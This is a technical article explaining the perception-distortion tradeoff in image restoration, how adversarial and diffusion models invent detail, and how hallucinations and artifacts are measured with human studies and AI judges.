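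Restoration may not help at all if the purpose is recognition. In *On The Classification-Distortion-Perception Tradeoff*, Liu, Zhang and Xiong (2019) added a third quantity, the error rate of a program that sorts the restored images into two classes, and proved that low distortion, naturalness and a low error rate can also conflict. They also showed that restoration never lowers the best achievable error rate below that of the damaged input. No classifier can tell the order of the two pixels better than chance, however crisp the restored stripe looks. Liu and colleagues recommend classifying the damaged image directly when the type of damage is known.

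The theorem also limits what human feedback could achieve. Its curve applies to every program that sees only the damaged input, including one trained on preferences, so feedback can move a model along the curve or closer to it but never past it. Collecting ratings doesn't necessarily avoid the conflict, because if raters score how closely an output matches its reference, a loss fitted to their scores is a measure of distortion and the proof covers it. Adversarial training reduces blur without any ratings, so a lack of feedback is a poor explanation for blur, which comes from the choice of loss.

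### Choosing a point on the curve

People prefer different balances between low distortion and realism, so several methods let the user choose. The older method trains a generative adversarial network on a weighted sum of distortion and adversarial loss, but each new weight requires training another model. The closed form suggests averaging the outputs of two existing models instead, which needs no further training.

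Freirich and colleagues blended the outputs of two super-resolution networks: EDSR, which has low pixel error, and ESRGAN, which is trained adversarially and produces sharper images. A blend with 12% EDSR had nearly the same root-mean-square error as a version of the older SRGAN (18.15 against 18.09) but was closer to natural images. The blends were also nearer than the twelve individual models compared to the estimated curve of optimal trade-offs between error and closeness to natural images. The researchers estimated this closeness from the means and covariances of small patches, which gives only a lower bound on the Wasserstein distance.

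A single diffusion model can cover the same range. Such a model normally adds a little fresh noise at each step as it cleans up the picture. Wang, Bi and colleagues (2025), in *Traversing Distortion-Perception Tradeoff using a Single Score-Based Generative Model*, multiply the variance of this noise by a number between 0 and 1. In theory, 0 gives the average image and 1 gives a random candidate. They proved that the settings in between are optimal when the candidates for a given input follow a Gaussian distribution, the many-dimensional bell curve. Their standard of naturalness is stricter than Blau and Michaeli's because it compares the outputs with the candidates for a single input. A method that meets this standard perfectly always has exactly twice the minimum error. *Stage-wise Distortion-Perception Traversal in Zero-shot Inverse Problems with Diffusion Models* (2026) also uses diffusion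 models to move along the curve.

*Flow Map Denoisers* (Zilberstein, Mardani and Segarra, 2026) uses a related type of model, which learns to move a noisy image gradually towards a clean one. The network predicts the average direction of this movement over an interval whose length the user sets. An interval of zero gives the average image, and the full interval gives an image that follows the natural distribution. In a test much like the stripes, with two equally likely groups of answers, the shortest interval put the results midway between the groups, and longer intervals gradually recovered both.

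Zilberstein and colleagues proved that every setting is optimal only for Gaussian data with the same variance in all directions. They saw similar behaviour when removing noise from photographs of faces. In tasks such as deblurring and super-resolution, the setting also affects how well the output agrees with the input, so the results follow the theoretical curve only approximately. The setting is one number for the whole picture, as in the diffusion method of Wang, Bi and colleagues. A user who turns it up to get crisp grass therefore also gets crisp letters on a sign, even where the camera never resolved the letters.

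## How adversarial and diffusion training replace blur with invented detail

A pixel loss compares brightness position by position, so a model gets a lower loss by outputting grey than by guessing a stripe. Researchers have made sharp outputs more likely by comparing features instead of pixels, training against a discriminator, and teaching models to remove noise, but none of these methods adds information about which stripe is correct.

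### Comparing features instead of pixels

A feature loss passes the output and the reference through a second network and compares that network's internal signals:

$$L_{\text{feat}}(\hat{x},x) = \sum_l w_l\,\lVert \phi_l(\hat{x}) - \phi_l(x)\rVert^2$$

Here $\phi_l$ is the set of signals, or features, in layer $l$, and $w_l$ is that layer's weight. The second network is often VGG, which was trained to classify photographs. LPIPS is a loss of this kind whose weights are fitted to people's judgements of which of two distorted patches looks closer to the original. A model trained with LPIPS therefore reflects some human judgement, although nobody rated that model's own outputs.

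Suppose one feature is contrast, the absolute difference between the two pixels. Both stripes have a contrast of 1 and grey has 0, so this feature adds a loss of 1 for grey and nothing for either stripe. Suppose another feature is the direction of the edge, +1 for (0, 1) and −1 for (1, 0). Grey has a value of 0 and an expected loss of 1, while a guessed stripe has a loss of 0 or 4, or 2 on average. With equal weights, grey and a guessed stripe tie at a total of 2. Feature losses still favour averages wherever the input doesn't determine a feature, and *Hallucination Score* notes that they reduce blur without fully removing it.

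*ESRGAN* (Wang, Yu and colleagues, 2018) improved the feature loss by taking VGG features from before the activation function, which sets negative values to zero and so discards part of the signal. These features gave better guidance on brightness and texture.

A later experiment suggests that such losses are not enough on their own. In *One-Step Effective Diffusion Network for Real-World Image Super-Resolution*, Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024) trained their model OSEDiff with only squared error and LPIPS, then with an added loss that pulls outputs towards natural images. The two versions had almost the same LPIPS on RealSR (0.293 and 0.292), but the added loss raised MUSIQ, an automatic score that rates an image without comparing it to a reference, from 65.2 to 69.1.

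### Training against a discriminator

*Photo-Realistic Single Image Super-Resolution Using a Generative Adversarial Network* (2016) introduced SRGAN, which adds an adversarial loss to a content loss. In its simplest form, the generator minimises

$$L_G = L_{\text{content}}(\hat{x},x) - \lambda \log D(\hat{x})$$

where $D(\hat{x})$ is the probability that the discriminator assigns to the output being a real photograph. Suppose it gives grey 1% and either stripe 50%. The adversarial term is then $4.6\lambda$ for grey and $0.7\lambda$ for a stripe. A guessed stripe has 0.25 more squared error per pixel, so it has the lower total loss once $\lambda$ exceeds about 0.06.

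In opinion tests, people rated SRGAN's fourfold enlargements as much more photo-realistic than those of earlier methods. Adversarial training thus brought outputs closer to what people like without training on any human ratings. ESRGAN later changed the discriminator's task to estimating whether a real photograph looks more realistic than a generated one.

The discriminator in this formula receives only the output, so the adversarial term does not penalise a back-to-front stripe. The content loss does, but training cannot reduce that penalty if the input does not show which order is correct.

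Discriminators can also miss visible defects. Wu, Sun and colleagues point out that discriminators are usually trained from scratch alongside the generator and may never learn the full range of natural images. A discriminator that has learned little about leaves might accept a woven pattern as foliage. Adversarial training is also unstable, and methods that suppress the resulting artifacts still have difficulty producing more natural detail.

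### Encoding a photograph and describing it in words

Diffusion models start with training on a much broader range of images, but they can get the subject of a picture wrong. *SeeSR* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2023) shows a badly degraded photograph of a ship that one diffusion model restored as a bird and another as a fish. A third, StableSR, produced something between a ship and a building. The researchers chose this example to demonstrate their own model, which did produce a ship, but the steps of the diffusion process explain how such errors arise.

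Stable Diffusion works on a compressed version of the image. Its encoder turns 512 by 512 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each position, one forty-eighth as many numbers as in the original image. Each position covers 8 by 8 pixels, so a ship's name in letters eight pixels high takes up about one row of the grid. StableSR sends extra signals from the encoder directly to the decoder, partly to make up for information lost in compression. The SeeSR and OSEDiff papers both report trouble with small lettering in models based on Stable Diffusion. Compression probably contributes, though neither paper isolates its effect.

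SUPIR's encoder learned from clean images, so it can represent noise or compression damage as part of the scene. To prevent this, Yu and colleagues retrained it on pairs of damaged and clean images, using the squared error between their decoded versions.

The compressed photograph then guides the diffusion model. In SeeSR, it passes through a ControlNet, a trainable copy of part of the diffusion model that feeds signals into the frozen original. A second network tags the objects in the photograph, and the diffusion model receives the tags as text. The bird came from a similar step in PASD, a rival model, which used a wrong caption. In a related test, the tag "airplane" distorted a ship. *Pixel-Aware Stable Diffusion for Realistic Image Super-resolution and Personalized Stylization* (2023), which introduced PASD, acknowledges that inaccurate semantic information can lead to unfaithful detail.

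SeeSR's tagging network was trained on pairs of clean and damaged images to give the damaged one the same tags that an existing tagger gives the clean one. It still makes mistakes on heavily degraded photographs. A high threshold for accepting tags leaves out objects, while a low one admits more wrong tags.

Even accurate text can move an output away from its reference. Wu, Sun and colleagues retrained OSEDiff without text, with tags, and with long captions from a language model. On DRealSR, PSNR was 28.5 dB without text, 27.9 dB with tags and 27.7 dB with captions, while MUSIQ rose from 62.1 to 64.7 to 65.7. A correct tag such as "leaves" prompts the model to draw crisp leaves, which will rarely match the real ones, so this experiment does not separate the effects of wrong and correct words.

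Text prompts can also affect the wrong part of the image. *SRSR* (2025) refocuses the text's influence on particular regions without retraining the model, and reports significant gains in reference-based scores for SeeSR and OSEDiff. A false caption does not always cause harm. Yu and colleagues show a case in which SUPIR did not add the absent content that a caption described, but in other cases their prompts changed the material of a hat and the features of a face.

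### The denoising loss is also a squared error

To train the denoiser, software mixes the compressed reference $z_0$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to give $z_t = \alpha_t z_0 + \beta_t \epsilon$. SeeSR then minimises

$$L = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(z_t, z_{LR}, t, p)\rVert^2$$

where $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network's estimate of the noise, $z_{LR}$ the compressed damaged photograph, $t$ the noise level and $p$ the information from the tagging network. Removing the estimated noise gives an estimate of the clean image. At any one noise level, its squared error is a fixed multiple of the squared error in the noise. The best single prediction is therefore again the average of the candidates.

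The final picture is sharp because the model makes many such predictions, each from a less noisy image. Call the stripe (0, 1) $x = +1$ and the stripe (1, 0) $x = -1$, and let $z$ be a noisy reading of $x$. The average of the candidates is

$$\mathbb{E}[x \mid z] = \tanh(\alpha_t z/\beta_t^2)$$

If $\alpha_t^2 + \beta_t^2 = 1$ and the reading is 0.5, this average is 0.05 early on, when $\alpha_t = 0.1$, and 0.98 later, when $\alpha_t = 0.9$. The first prediction is almost grey. The model moves slightly towards it, which makes one stripe slightly more probable, so the next prediction is closer to that stripe. Random noise determines which full stripe the process ends at.

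Like a pixel loss, the denoising loss gives every number equal weight. If errors are the same size everywhere, a face that covers 8 by 8 positions of the 64 by 64 grid accounts for 1.6% of the loss, while trees that fill half the picture account for 50%. This weighting matters because a network with limited capacity can't predict everything perfectly, and training mainly reduces the errors that add most to the loss. Turning a face into someone else's may therefore add less to the loss than small errors spread across the leaves.

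### What the pre-trained model contributes

Bayes' rule describes how the input and the prior combine:

$$p(x \mid y) \propto p(y \mid x)\,p(x)$$

The term $p(y \mid x)$ is the probability that the original $x$ would produce the damaged photograph $y$, and $p(x)$ is how common such an image is. Few candidates fit a clear photograph, but many fit a very blurred one about equally well, so the result is then more likely to be the more common image. An unusual fishing boat could come out as an ordinary one. For a text-to-image model, "common" means common in its training data, which Wu, Yang and colleagues put at more than five billion captioned images.

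The prior often supplies the right kind of object. Wu, Yang and colleagues ran an object detector on 5,000 images. Its average precision, on a scale of 0 to 100, was 5 on the enlarged damaged images, 21.1 on SeeSR's restorations and 49.1 on the originals. Liu and colleagues proved that restoration cannot improve the best achievable classification, so the restorations probably helped by putting existing information into a form that this detector could use.

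In a user study, 20 participants compared six models' restorations of 16 real low-quality photographs and chose the best one for each. They could see the input, but no reference images existed. They chose SeeSR 57% of the time and never chose Real-ESRGAN, an adversarially trained model. SeeSR was not trained on human preferences, so a generative prior can bring a model closer to people's choices without such training.

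Some invented detail comes from an avoidable mismatch between training and use. Training never turns an image into completely pure noise, but most diffusion models start from pure noise when they restore a photograph. Wu, Yang and colleagues found that this mismatch led models to enhance damage in smooth areas as if it were content, which produced false texture in skies. Mixing the compressed input into the starting noise removed much of that texture.

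### Guidance and deliberately bad examples

A method called classifier-free guidance exaggerates the effect of a text prompt. At each step, SUPIR makes one prediction with words that describe the content and good quality, and another with words such as "blur", "dirty" and "oversmooth". It then combines them:

$$z_{t-1} = z_{t-1}^{\text{pos}} + \lambda_{\text{cfg}}\,(z_{t-1}^{\text{pos}} - z_{t-1}^{\text{neg}})$$

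Yu and colleagues set $\lambda_{\text{cfg}}$ to 7.5. If the two predictions for a value are 0.6 and 0.5, the result is $0.6 + 7.5 \times 0.1 = 1.35$, well above both. Strong guidance can therefore produce an image that is improbable under the model.

SUPIR's training data originally consisted of good images, so the model had no examples of what the negative words meant, and using them could introduce artifacts. Yu and colleagues had SDXL, the text-to-image model inside SUPIR, generate 100,000 images that matched the negative words, and added them to the training data. Their comparison also includes MANIQA, another automatic score that needs no reference:

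| Bad examples in training | Quality words used | PSNR | LPIPS (lower is better) | MANIQA | MUSIQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | None | 22.90 dB | 0.301 | 0.313 | 68.9 |
| Yes | Positive | 22.31 dB | 0.311 | 0.402 | 72.0 |
| Yes | Negative | 20.63 dB | 0.360 | 0.468 | 73.6 |
| Yes | Both | 20.66 dB | 0.341 | 0.474 | 73.7 |
| No | Both | 21.79 dB | 0.314 | 0.318 | 72.7 |

When the training data included the bad examples, using both the positive and negative words raised SUPIR's MUSIQ and MANIQA scores but lowered PSNR by 2.2 dB, or about two thirds more squared error. Most of that loss came from the negative words. Harmless texture also lowers PSNR, so these scores don't measure how much of the new detail was objectionable. The word lists reflect the researchers' view of what people dislike, so human preferences influence SUPIR's outputs even though nobody rated them during training.

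After the last step, the decoder turns each group of four numbers back into 8 by 8 coloured pixels, or 192 values, and so has to supply fine texture itself. Colours can shift too. StableSR corrects them by giving each colour channel the same mean and variance as in the input:

$$y^c = \frac{\hat{y}^c - \mu_{\hat{y}}^c}{\sigma_{\hat{y}}^c}\,\sigma_x^c + \mu_x^c$$

In this formula, $x$ is the low-resolution input, $\hat{y}$ is the generated image and $c$ is the colour channel. The correction applies to the whole picture, so it can't fix the colour of a single object.

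### Restoration in a single step

OSEDiff encodes the photograph, extracts tags, removes "noise" once and decodes the result. It uses the compressed photograph $z_L$ itself as the starting point, with no added randomness:

$$\hat{z}_H = \frac{z_L - \beta_T\,\epsilon_\theta(z_L; T, c)}{\alpha_T}$$

Here $T$ is the highest noise level and $c$ the tags. OSEDiff takes 0.11 seconds on a high-end processor, compared with 4.3 seconds for SeeSR. *Adversarial Diffusion Compression for Real-World Image Super-Resolution* (2024) argues that OSEDiff, with about 1.8 billion parameters, may still need more computing power and storage than some devices have.

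A single prediction trained only on squared error would be blurred, so OSEDiff's training adds two losses, LPIPS and variational score distillation. Variational score distillation adds noise to OSEDiff's outputs and uses two diffusion models to estimate that noise. One is the original Stable Diffusion, and the other is continually retrained on OSEDiff's outputs. The difference between their estimates indicates how to make an output look more like an image Stable Diffusion would generate for the same tags, which is how this loss defines a natural image. A wrong tag therefore distorts the training target as well as the input.

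Fifteen volunteers compared seven models on 20 photographs, giving equal weight to quality and consistency with the input. OSEDiff came second, slightly behind SeeSR. OSEDiff always produces the same restoration from a given input, but the details it invents can still be wrong.

Another approach follows the optimal solution of Freirich and colleagues, which starts from the average image and moves it the shortest distance to natural ones. *Efficient Image Restoration via Latent Consistency Flow Matching* (Cohen, Achituve and colleagues, 2025) does this with compressed representations of images. One network estimates the average, a little noise is added, and a second network moves the result towards high-quality images. The method only approximates the optimal solution, because an average of compressed representations does not generally decode to the average image.

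### How much uncertainty realism adds

Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues (2024), in *Looks Too Good To Be True*, derive a limit that applies to all these methods. They define the inherent uncertainty of a restoration problem as

$$U_{\text{inherent}} = N(X \mid Y) = \frac{1}{2\pi e}\exp\!\Big(\tfrac{2}{d}\,h(X \mid Y)\Big)$$

Here $X$ is the clean image, $Y$ is the damaged one and $d$ is the number of values in the image. The entropy $h(X \mid Y)$ measures how spread out the candidates are once $Y$ is known. The rest of the formula converts this entropy into a variance, so $N$ equals the variance for a single value with a bell-curve distribution. In the earlier example of a noisy pixel, the inherent uncertainty is therefore 0.5, the variance of the candidates. The definition assumes a continuous range of candidates, so it does not apply to the example of the two stripes.

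A program's own uncertainty is the same quantity calculated for its error, $\hat{X} - X$. Perfect perceptual quality means here that, for every input, the outputs have the same distribution as the candidates. The output and the true image are then independent draws from one distribution. According to the entropy power inequality, a standard result in information theory, combining two independent quantities gives at least the sum of their values of $N$:

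$$N(\hat{X}-X \mid Y) \;\ge\; N(\hat{X} \mid Y) + N(X \mid Y) \;=\; 2\,N(X \mid Y)$$

Perfect quality therefore means at least twice the inherent uncertainty. For the noisy pixel, a randomly drawn candidate has an error variance of $0.5 + 0.5 = 1$, twice the minimum.

Imperfect quality has a cost too. If $P$ is the allowed distance from the candidates' distribution, measured as a Rényi divergence of order ½, the minimum uncertainty is at least $\eta(P)$ times the inherent uncertainty, with

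$$\eta(P) = 2e^{2P/d} - \sqrt{\left(2e^{2P/d}-1\right)^2-1}$$

At a divergence of 0.1 per value, the factor is 1.40. It rises to 1.75 at 0.01 and 2 at zero, so it increases most steeply over the last improvements in realism. Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues conclude that the tradeoff is more severe for larger images, because a fixed total divergence means less divergence per value. But total divergence usually grows with image size, so that comparison holds larger images to a stricter standard.

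The result also depends on the strict definition of quality. Multiplying the noisy reading by 0.71, as in the earlier example, matches the overall distribution of natural values, but its uncertainty is only 0.5 because the output is fixed once the reading is known. Any program without randomness has the same uncertainty, even one that adds a moustache to every face, because this measure captures how unpredictable an error is rather than how much false detail a picture contains. *Hallucination Score* argues that entropy does not necessarily distinguish between realistic errors that people would judge very differently.

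Cohen, Kligvasser and colleagues compared super-resolution models, ranging from EDSR and ESRGAN to diffusion models, on fourfold enlargement of bicubically downsampled images. No model combined low uncertainty with high scores on three automatic measures of quality. Among the models closest to that combination, small gains in quality came with large increases in uncertainty. Diffusion models that filled in missing parts of pictures showed a similar pattern.

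These results fit the theorem but don't test it directly. Entropy is very hard to estimate for whole images, so the researchers used an upper bound calculated from the covariance of the errors. That bound is closely related to squared error, which may explain part of its strong correlation with distortion. Direct estimates on 9-by-9-pixel patches gave similar trends. None of the experiments counted false details.

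### Feedback and missing information

This limit, like the perception-distortion curve, still applies to models trained on preferences. A model can learn what people like from ratings collected during training, and possibly something about images in general, but those ratings contain no information about the particular scene in a new photograph.

Suppose a blurred digit on a number plate has a 50% chance of being an 8, a 30% chance of being a 3 and a 20% chance of being a 6. A model that samples a digit according to these probabilities is right $0.5^2 + 0.3^2 + 0.2^2 = 38\%$ of the time. A model that always returns 8 is right 50% of the time, and no model with only this input can do better. Feedback could encourage a model to choose the most probable digit or to leave it blurred. But raters who see only the blurred input may prefer any crisp digit.

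Feedback can do more to reduce errors that are avoidable given the input, such as those from a poor caption or excessive guidance, but engineers can often reduce these without ratings. For example, when Yu and colleagues replaced the component that connects the input to SUPIR's diffusion model, PSNR rose from 19.5 to 20.7 dB while MUSIQ hardly changed (74.0 to 73.7).

A person can lower the limit itself by supplying facts about the scene. SUPIR had difficulty with a blurred bicycle in the distance until a user described it in a prompt. The prompt becomes part of the input $Y$ and, if the user knows what was there, rules out some of the candidates.

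## Artifacts and hallucinations in restored and generated images

Pixel losses, mismatched training pairs and generative priors cause different defects in the output image. Some are obvious from the image alone, while others can be seen only by comparing it with the original.

| Defect | Appearance | Usual cause | Visible without the original? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over-smoothing | Waxy skin, grass like felt | A pixel loss is lowest for the average of the possible originals | Yes |
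| Ringing | Pale or dark bands beside edges | The photograph already has such bands and the training inputs did not, so the model strengthens them | Yes |
| False repeated texture | A woven or scaly pattern on leaves, sky or water | The model treats noise as detail, or a discriminator accepts the wrong texture | Usually |
| Over-sharpening | Harsh outlines, gritty surfaces | The model learned from heavier damage than the photograph has, or its guidance is too strong | Yes |
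| Colour shift | A wrong tint over an object or the whole picture | Colours drift while a diffusion model generates and decodes the image | Only if it is large |
| Garbled text | Letters that melt together or spell another word | The compressed image has few numbers per letter, and the prior fills the gap | Malformed letters, but not a wrong word |
| Altered faces | Distorted features, or a different person | Many faces fit the input, and the prior favours common ones | Distortion, but not a changed identity |
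| Extra or fused limbs | Six fingers, or an arm that merges with a chair | Uncertain; hands vary greatly in pose and fill little of the picture, so errors there add little to the loss | Yes |

Some of these causes have stronger evidence than others. Wang, Xie and colleagues removed halos by changing only the simulated damage in the training pairs, which is close to a controlled test. The explanation for extra fingers is mostly inferred from how the denoising loss treats small regions.

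### What counts as a hallucination

A wrong word or a substituted face can look natural, so a search for visible defects would miss it. The two-part definition in *Hallucination Score* therefore refers to both the damaged input and the reference. In the two-pixel stripe example, an output of two white pixels is always a hallucination, because it could not have produced an input with a brightness of 0.5. A reversed stripe could have produced that input, so it counts as a hallucination only to the extent that a person would find it anomalous.

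The severity depends on whether the false detail changes the meaning of the scene and on how unpleasant it is to look at. The researchers illustrate five types with SeeSR's restorations:

- incorrect semantics, such as feathers on a stone
- jarring changes to a scene whose general content survives
- distorted details, where a texture is noticeably wrong
- loss of details that viewers would notice
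- errors in text, which may change few pixels but often change the meaning

The paper treats a boat added to open water, or a face turned into something else, as more serious than a wrong texture on a shirt. Its definition of hallucination is most lenient towards believable errors. A restored face that looks natural but is a different person's may not seem wrong to viewers unless they know the real person or look closely at the reference image. The paper acknowledges that its method for reducing hallucinations works only on implausible ones.

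### Testing an AI judge against people

The score comes from GPT-4o, a general-purpose AI model that accepts images. The model receives the input, the output, the reference and written instructions, and returns a whole number from 1 to 5 with a short explanation. A 1 means several severe hallucinations, a 3 means minor additions (mostly of texture), and a 5 means no hallucinations. Six runs on the same 3,000 restorations gave nearly the same scores.

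In two outputs that scored 1, PASD replaced dry ground in a park with water, and SeeSR added people and posters to a train. StableSR changed the logos and lettering on people's shirts.

To check GPT-4o against people, the researchers took a patch from each of 92 photographs and restored it separately with StableSR, SeeSR and PASD. Eleven people rated all 276 outputs on the same scale while viewing the input and the reference. GPT-4o's scores differed from the average human rating about as much as an individual rater's did. This is a modest standard because it is easier to meet when raters disagree more. The rank correlation between GPT-4o's scores and the average ratings was 0.54, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 no relation. This was higher than for the existing image metrics in the comparison, but it supports conclusions about averages over thousands of images better than judgments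 of single images.

*VHA* tested the same instructions with a different AI model, Qwen3-VL-8B, on 540 outputs from six generative models. Two hundred people had rated these outputs for hallucination, with about twenty ratings per output. The rank correlation was again 0.54, so the earlier result does not seem to depend on GPT-4o or on those eleven raters.

VHA's own method breaks the judgement into specific questions. An AI model writes questions and short answers about the reference and, separately, about the output. For a shop sign, the reference might yield the question "What word is on the sign?" with the answer "BANK", while the output yields the answer "BARK". The method then measures how strongly each image supports each answer:

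$$s(I;q,a) = \ell(I;q,a) - \ell(\varnothing;q,a)$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability that the AI model assigns to the words of answer $a$, given question $q$ and image $I$. $\varnothing$ stands for no image, so the subtraction removes credit for answers that are easy to guess without the image. If BANK has a support of 6 from the reference and 1 from the output, the difference of 5 goes into an average for lost content. The method subtracts a margin of 0.5 from BARK's difference and puts the result into a separate average for added content. The final score is the sum of the two averages, and a higher score means more hallucination.

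This score had a rank correlation of 0.62 with the human ratings. Questions about scenes, objects and lettering alone reached 0.54, while questions about colour, edges and texture alone reached only 0.20. People who rate hallucination therefore seem to care much more about what a picture shows than about its exact texture. In the earlier example of the sign and the lawn, a pixel loss gives more weight to the texture.

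### Why the blurriest method scores best

*Hallucination Score* compares four models with bicubic enlargement, which uses no neural network. Three of the models use diffusion. The fourth, Swin2SR, is a regression model without a generative prior. All of them enlarged 3,000 patches with simulated damage:

| Method | Mean hallucination score (5 is best) | Outputs that scored 1 or 2 | MUSIQ (higher is better) |
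|---|---|---|---|
| Bicubic enlargement | 4.67 | – | 19.9 |
| Swin2SR | 3.38 | 19.3% | 44.4 |
| StableSR | 3.36 | 24.9% | 65.9 |
| SeeSR | 2.99 | 37.9% | 68.7 |
| PASD | 2.54 | 56.5% | 65.5 |

The paper also gives 2.45 for PASD on the same images, which fits the percentages better. The five methods ranked in the same order on real photographs from RealSR and DRealSR.

Bicubic enlargement computes each new pixel from its neighbours, so it can't add a feather or a letter that wasn't there. It does lose detail, but the researchers told GPT-4o not to count blur or missing detail as hallucination, reasoning that the input limits what any model can recover. This exemption is hard to reconcile with their own list of hallucination types, which includes the loss of noticeable details. It also means that a program that barely restores anything could get a nearly perfect score.

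Bicubic enlargement still averages below 5, although it invents nothing. GPT-4o may have mistaken enlarged noise and compression damage for added content. Almost a fifth of Swin2SR's outputs scored 1 or 2, which is harder to explain because the model has no generative prior. It may have sharpened noise into false texture, as other models do when their training pairs lack the kind of damage in the photograph. The eleven raters saw no outputs from either method, so there is no human check on these scores.

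*VHA* reports a similar result with a test that counts lost content as well as added content. On the RealSR photographs, bicubic enlargement scored 0.99 (lower is better), compared with 1.02 to 1.44 for six generative models. Its lead is therefore not due only to the GPT-4o test's exemption for blur. However, the two tests rank some models differently. On RealSR, SeeSR hallucinated more than StableSR according to GPT-4o's scores, but less according to VHA's.

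People can prefer a model that hallucinates. SeeSR scored 1 or 2 on 38% of the patches, yet participants in the study by Wu, Yang and colleagues chose it most often. Those participants judged different photographs and had no reference to check the details against. Training a model on choices like theirs would do little to stop it from inventing believable detail.

### How noticeable artifacts are

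A score for a whole picture does not show where the defect is, but earlier research on adversarially trained models had tried to locate artifacts directly. DeSRA, which Xie and colleagues introduced in 2023, compares the outputs of two versions of the same network, one trained adversarially and one trained on squared error. The squared-error version tends to blur uncertain regions instead of adding false texture, so a large difference between the two outputs suggests an artifact. DeSRA then fine-tunes the adversarial version on a few examples to suppress these artifacts. The DeSRA dataset contains 593 artifacts from three models, each outlined but not rated for how much it would bother a viewer.

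Molodetskikh, Malyshev and colleagues (2025), in *Prominence-Aware Artifact Detection and Dataset for Image Super-Resolution*, measured this missing quantity. They shrank 2,101 photographs to a quarter of their width and height and enlarged them again with eleven models. Automatic detectors and manual searches proposed regions that might contain artifacts. Crowd workers then saw the original beside the enlarged version, with the suspect region highlighted, and answered whether it contained a distorted object or texture. The prominence of an artifact is the share of people who said yes:

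$$p = \frac{\text{number of people who confirm a distortion}}{\text{number of people who answer}}$$

Thirty people judged each region. The researchers chose that number after collecting 264 votes on each of eleven test images and resampling those votes. With five voters, the result for an unclear artifact could fall almost anywhere between 0% and 100%, while with thirty the margin was about 20 percentage points either way. The researchers discarded all answers from anyone who failed a control question, which left 596 participants.

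The finished dataset has 1,302 examples. Molodetskikh and colleagues also collected votes on the DeSRA artifacts and found that 48% of them had a prominence below 50%. They describe these artifacts as unnoticed by most viewers. The participants knew where to look and had the original beside the output, so someone scrolling through a photo album would probably notice fewer.

Whether people see a restoration error as a defect depends heavily on where it is and what the image shows there. Most people confirmed a defect when a model failed to restore the regular holes in a radio's front panel or drew uneven lines on a carpet. Few objected to a badly restored water surface or to faint vertical lines on a floor in the background. If a loss penalised every false texture equally, much of the penalty would therefore come from defects that hardly anyone notices.

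The researchers also had people judge the regions that various detectors had flagged most strongly in each model's outputs. Average prominence ranged from 12% for DRCT, a model without a diffusion prior, to 45% for SUPIR and 48% for Real-ESRGAN. These averages cover only the worst suspected regions, so they do not show how often a typical output has an artifact. Real-ESRGAN may also have been at a disadvantage, because it was trained on much more heavily damaged images than the test inputs, which were clean photographs that the researchers had only shrunk. On six standard test sets, average prominence fell to 18% for SUPIR and 17% for Real-ESRGAN. SeeSR's fell from 32% to 7%, the lowest of the eight models in that test. Molodetskikh and colleagues suspect that the models do better on these datasets because researchers often use them for training and evaluation.

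### Detecting prominent artifacts

Molodetskikh and colleagues used 374 of their examples to train a small network that predicts prominence at every pixel. Its inputs are three maps of how the output differs from a comparison image. One map uses DISTS, which measures differences in structure and texture. Another combines LPIPS with a measure of how well edges survive, and the third shows where the differences are unusually uneven. The network minimises

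$$L = (\bar{P}_{\text{in}} - p)^2 + \bar{P}_{\text{out}}^{\,2}$$

where $\bar{P}_{\text{in}}$ is the average predicted prominence inside the artifact's outline, $\bar{P}_{\text{out}}$ is the average outside it, and $p$ is the share of people who confirmed the artifact. If 60% of people confirmed a defect, the loss is lowest when the network predicts 0.6 inside the outline and 0 elsewhere.

In practical use there is no original to compare with, so the detector compares the output with an enlargement from RLFN, a fast and simple model whose pictures are less sharp but mostly free of serious artifacts. The detector can therefore flag correctly restored fur or wire mesh as an error if RLFN left it blurred.

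In the test of eleven models, the detector flagged 99 regions, and at least half of the viewers confirmed a distortion in 38 of them. DISTS used by itself flagged 108 regions, with 38 confirmed, and DeSRA flagged 110, with 31 confirmed. Most of the regions the new detector flagged were false or trivial by the viewers' standard, and its advantage over DISTS was small. On the six standard test sets, it found eight confirmed artifacts and DISTS found nine.

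Molodetskikh and colleagues also deliberately exclude natural-looking but incorrect detail from the detector's scope, though they note that such errors could be critical when recognising faces or number plates. They add that large models such as SUPIR have started to replace whole objects, an error that a detector of strange textures may miss.

### Do people prefer pictures without artifacts?

One would expect people to like a picture less if it has a prominent artifact. In a separate study by the same researchers, 842 people saw pairs of enlarged pictures and chose the one they preferred, giving 16,720 votes in total. The researchers converted the votes into a score for each picture with the Bradley-Terry model, which assumes that

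$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \frac{e^{s_i}}{e^{s_i}+e^{s_j}}$$

where $s_i$ and $s_j$ are the scores of the two pictures. With equal scores, each picture wins half the time. If one score is higher by 1, that picture wins 73% of the time.

For each of twelve photographs, they then calculated the correlation between the scores of its enlarged versions and $1-p$, which is high when an artifact is hard to see. The correlation was 0.76 or more for five photographs, between 0.21 and 0.47 for another five, and −0.63 and −0.76 for the remaining two, where people tended to prefer the versions with more prominent artifacts.

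Molodetskikh and colleagues take the mostly positive values as evidence that people prefer pictures without artifacts, but this evidence is weak. The rank correlations they also report are consistent with groups of four pictures, so each value probably depends on very few points. The prominence of each artifact is also uncertain by about 20 percentage points. Chance could therefore account for much of the spread in the values.

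If the negative values are real, it is probably because people chose the sharper picture overall and tolerated a local defect. In the *DSPO* example, a sharper restoration likewise won despite a local hallucination. Training on such choices could preserve or even encourage some artifacts, so feedback on whole pictures is an unreliable way to remove a specific defect.

### Malformed people in generated pictures

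Text-to-image models have no original to match, so people can only judge whether a picture is plausible and fits its prompt. *Rich Human Feedback for Text-to-Image Generation* (Liang, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a dataset, RichHF-18K, with more detailed judgements than a choice between two pictures. Annotators marked the implausible regions in 18,000 generated images, the regions that didn't match the prompt, and the prompt words that the model had got wrong. A network trained on this dataset predicts where a new picture has defects.

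Li, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Anatomically Plausible Human Image Generation via Synthetic Localized Preferences*, concentrate on the human body. They wrote a benchmark of 500 prompts with the help of a language model, divided equally between individual body parts, meaningful hand gestures, contact between body parts, contact with objects, and full-body poses. An AI judge, Gemini-3-Pro, fails a picture if it has a severe error, such as:

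- extra, fused or inexplicably missing fingers
- facial features that have melted or are in the wrong place
- joints that bend in impossible directions
- surplus or missing limbs, or limbs that merge with clothing or furniture

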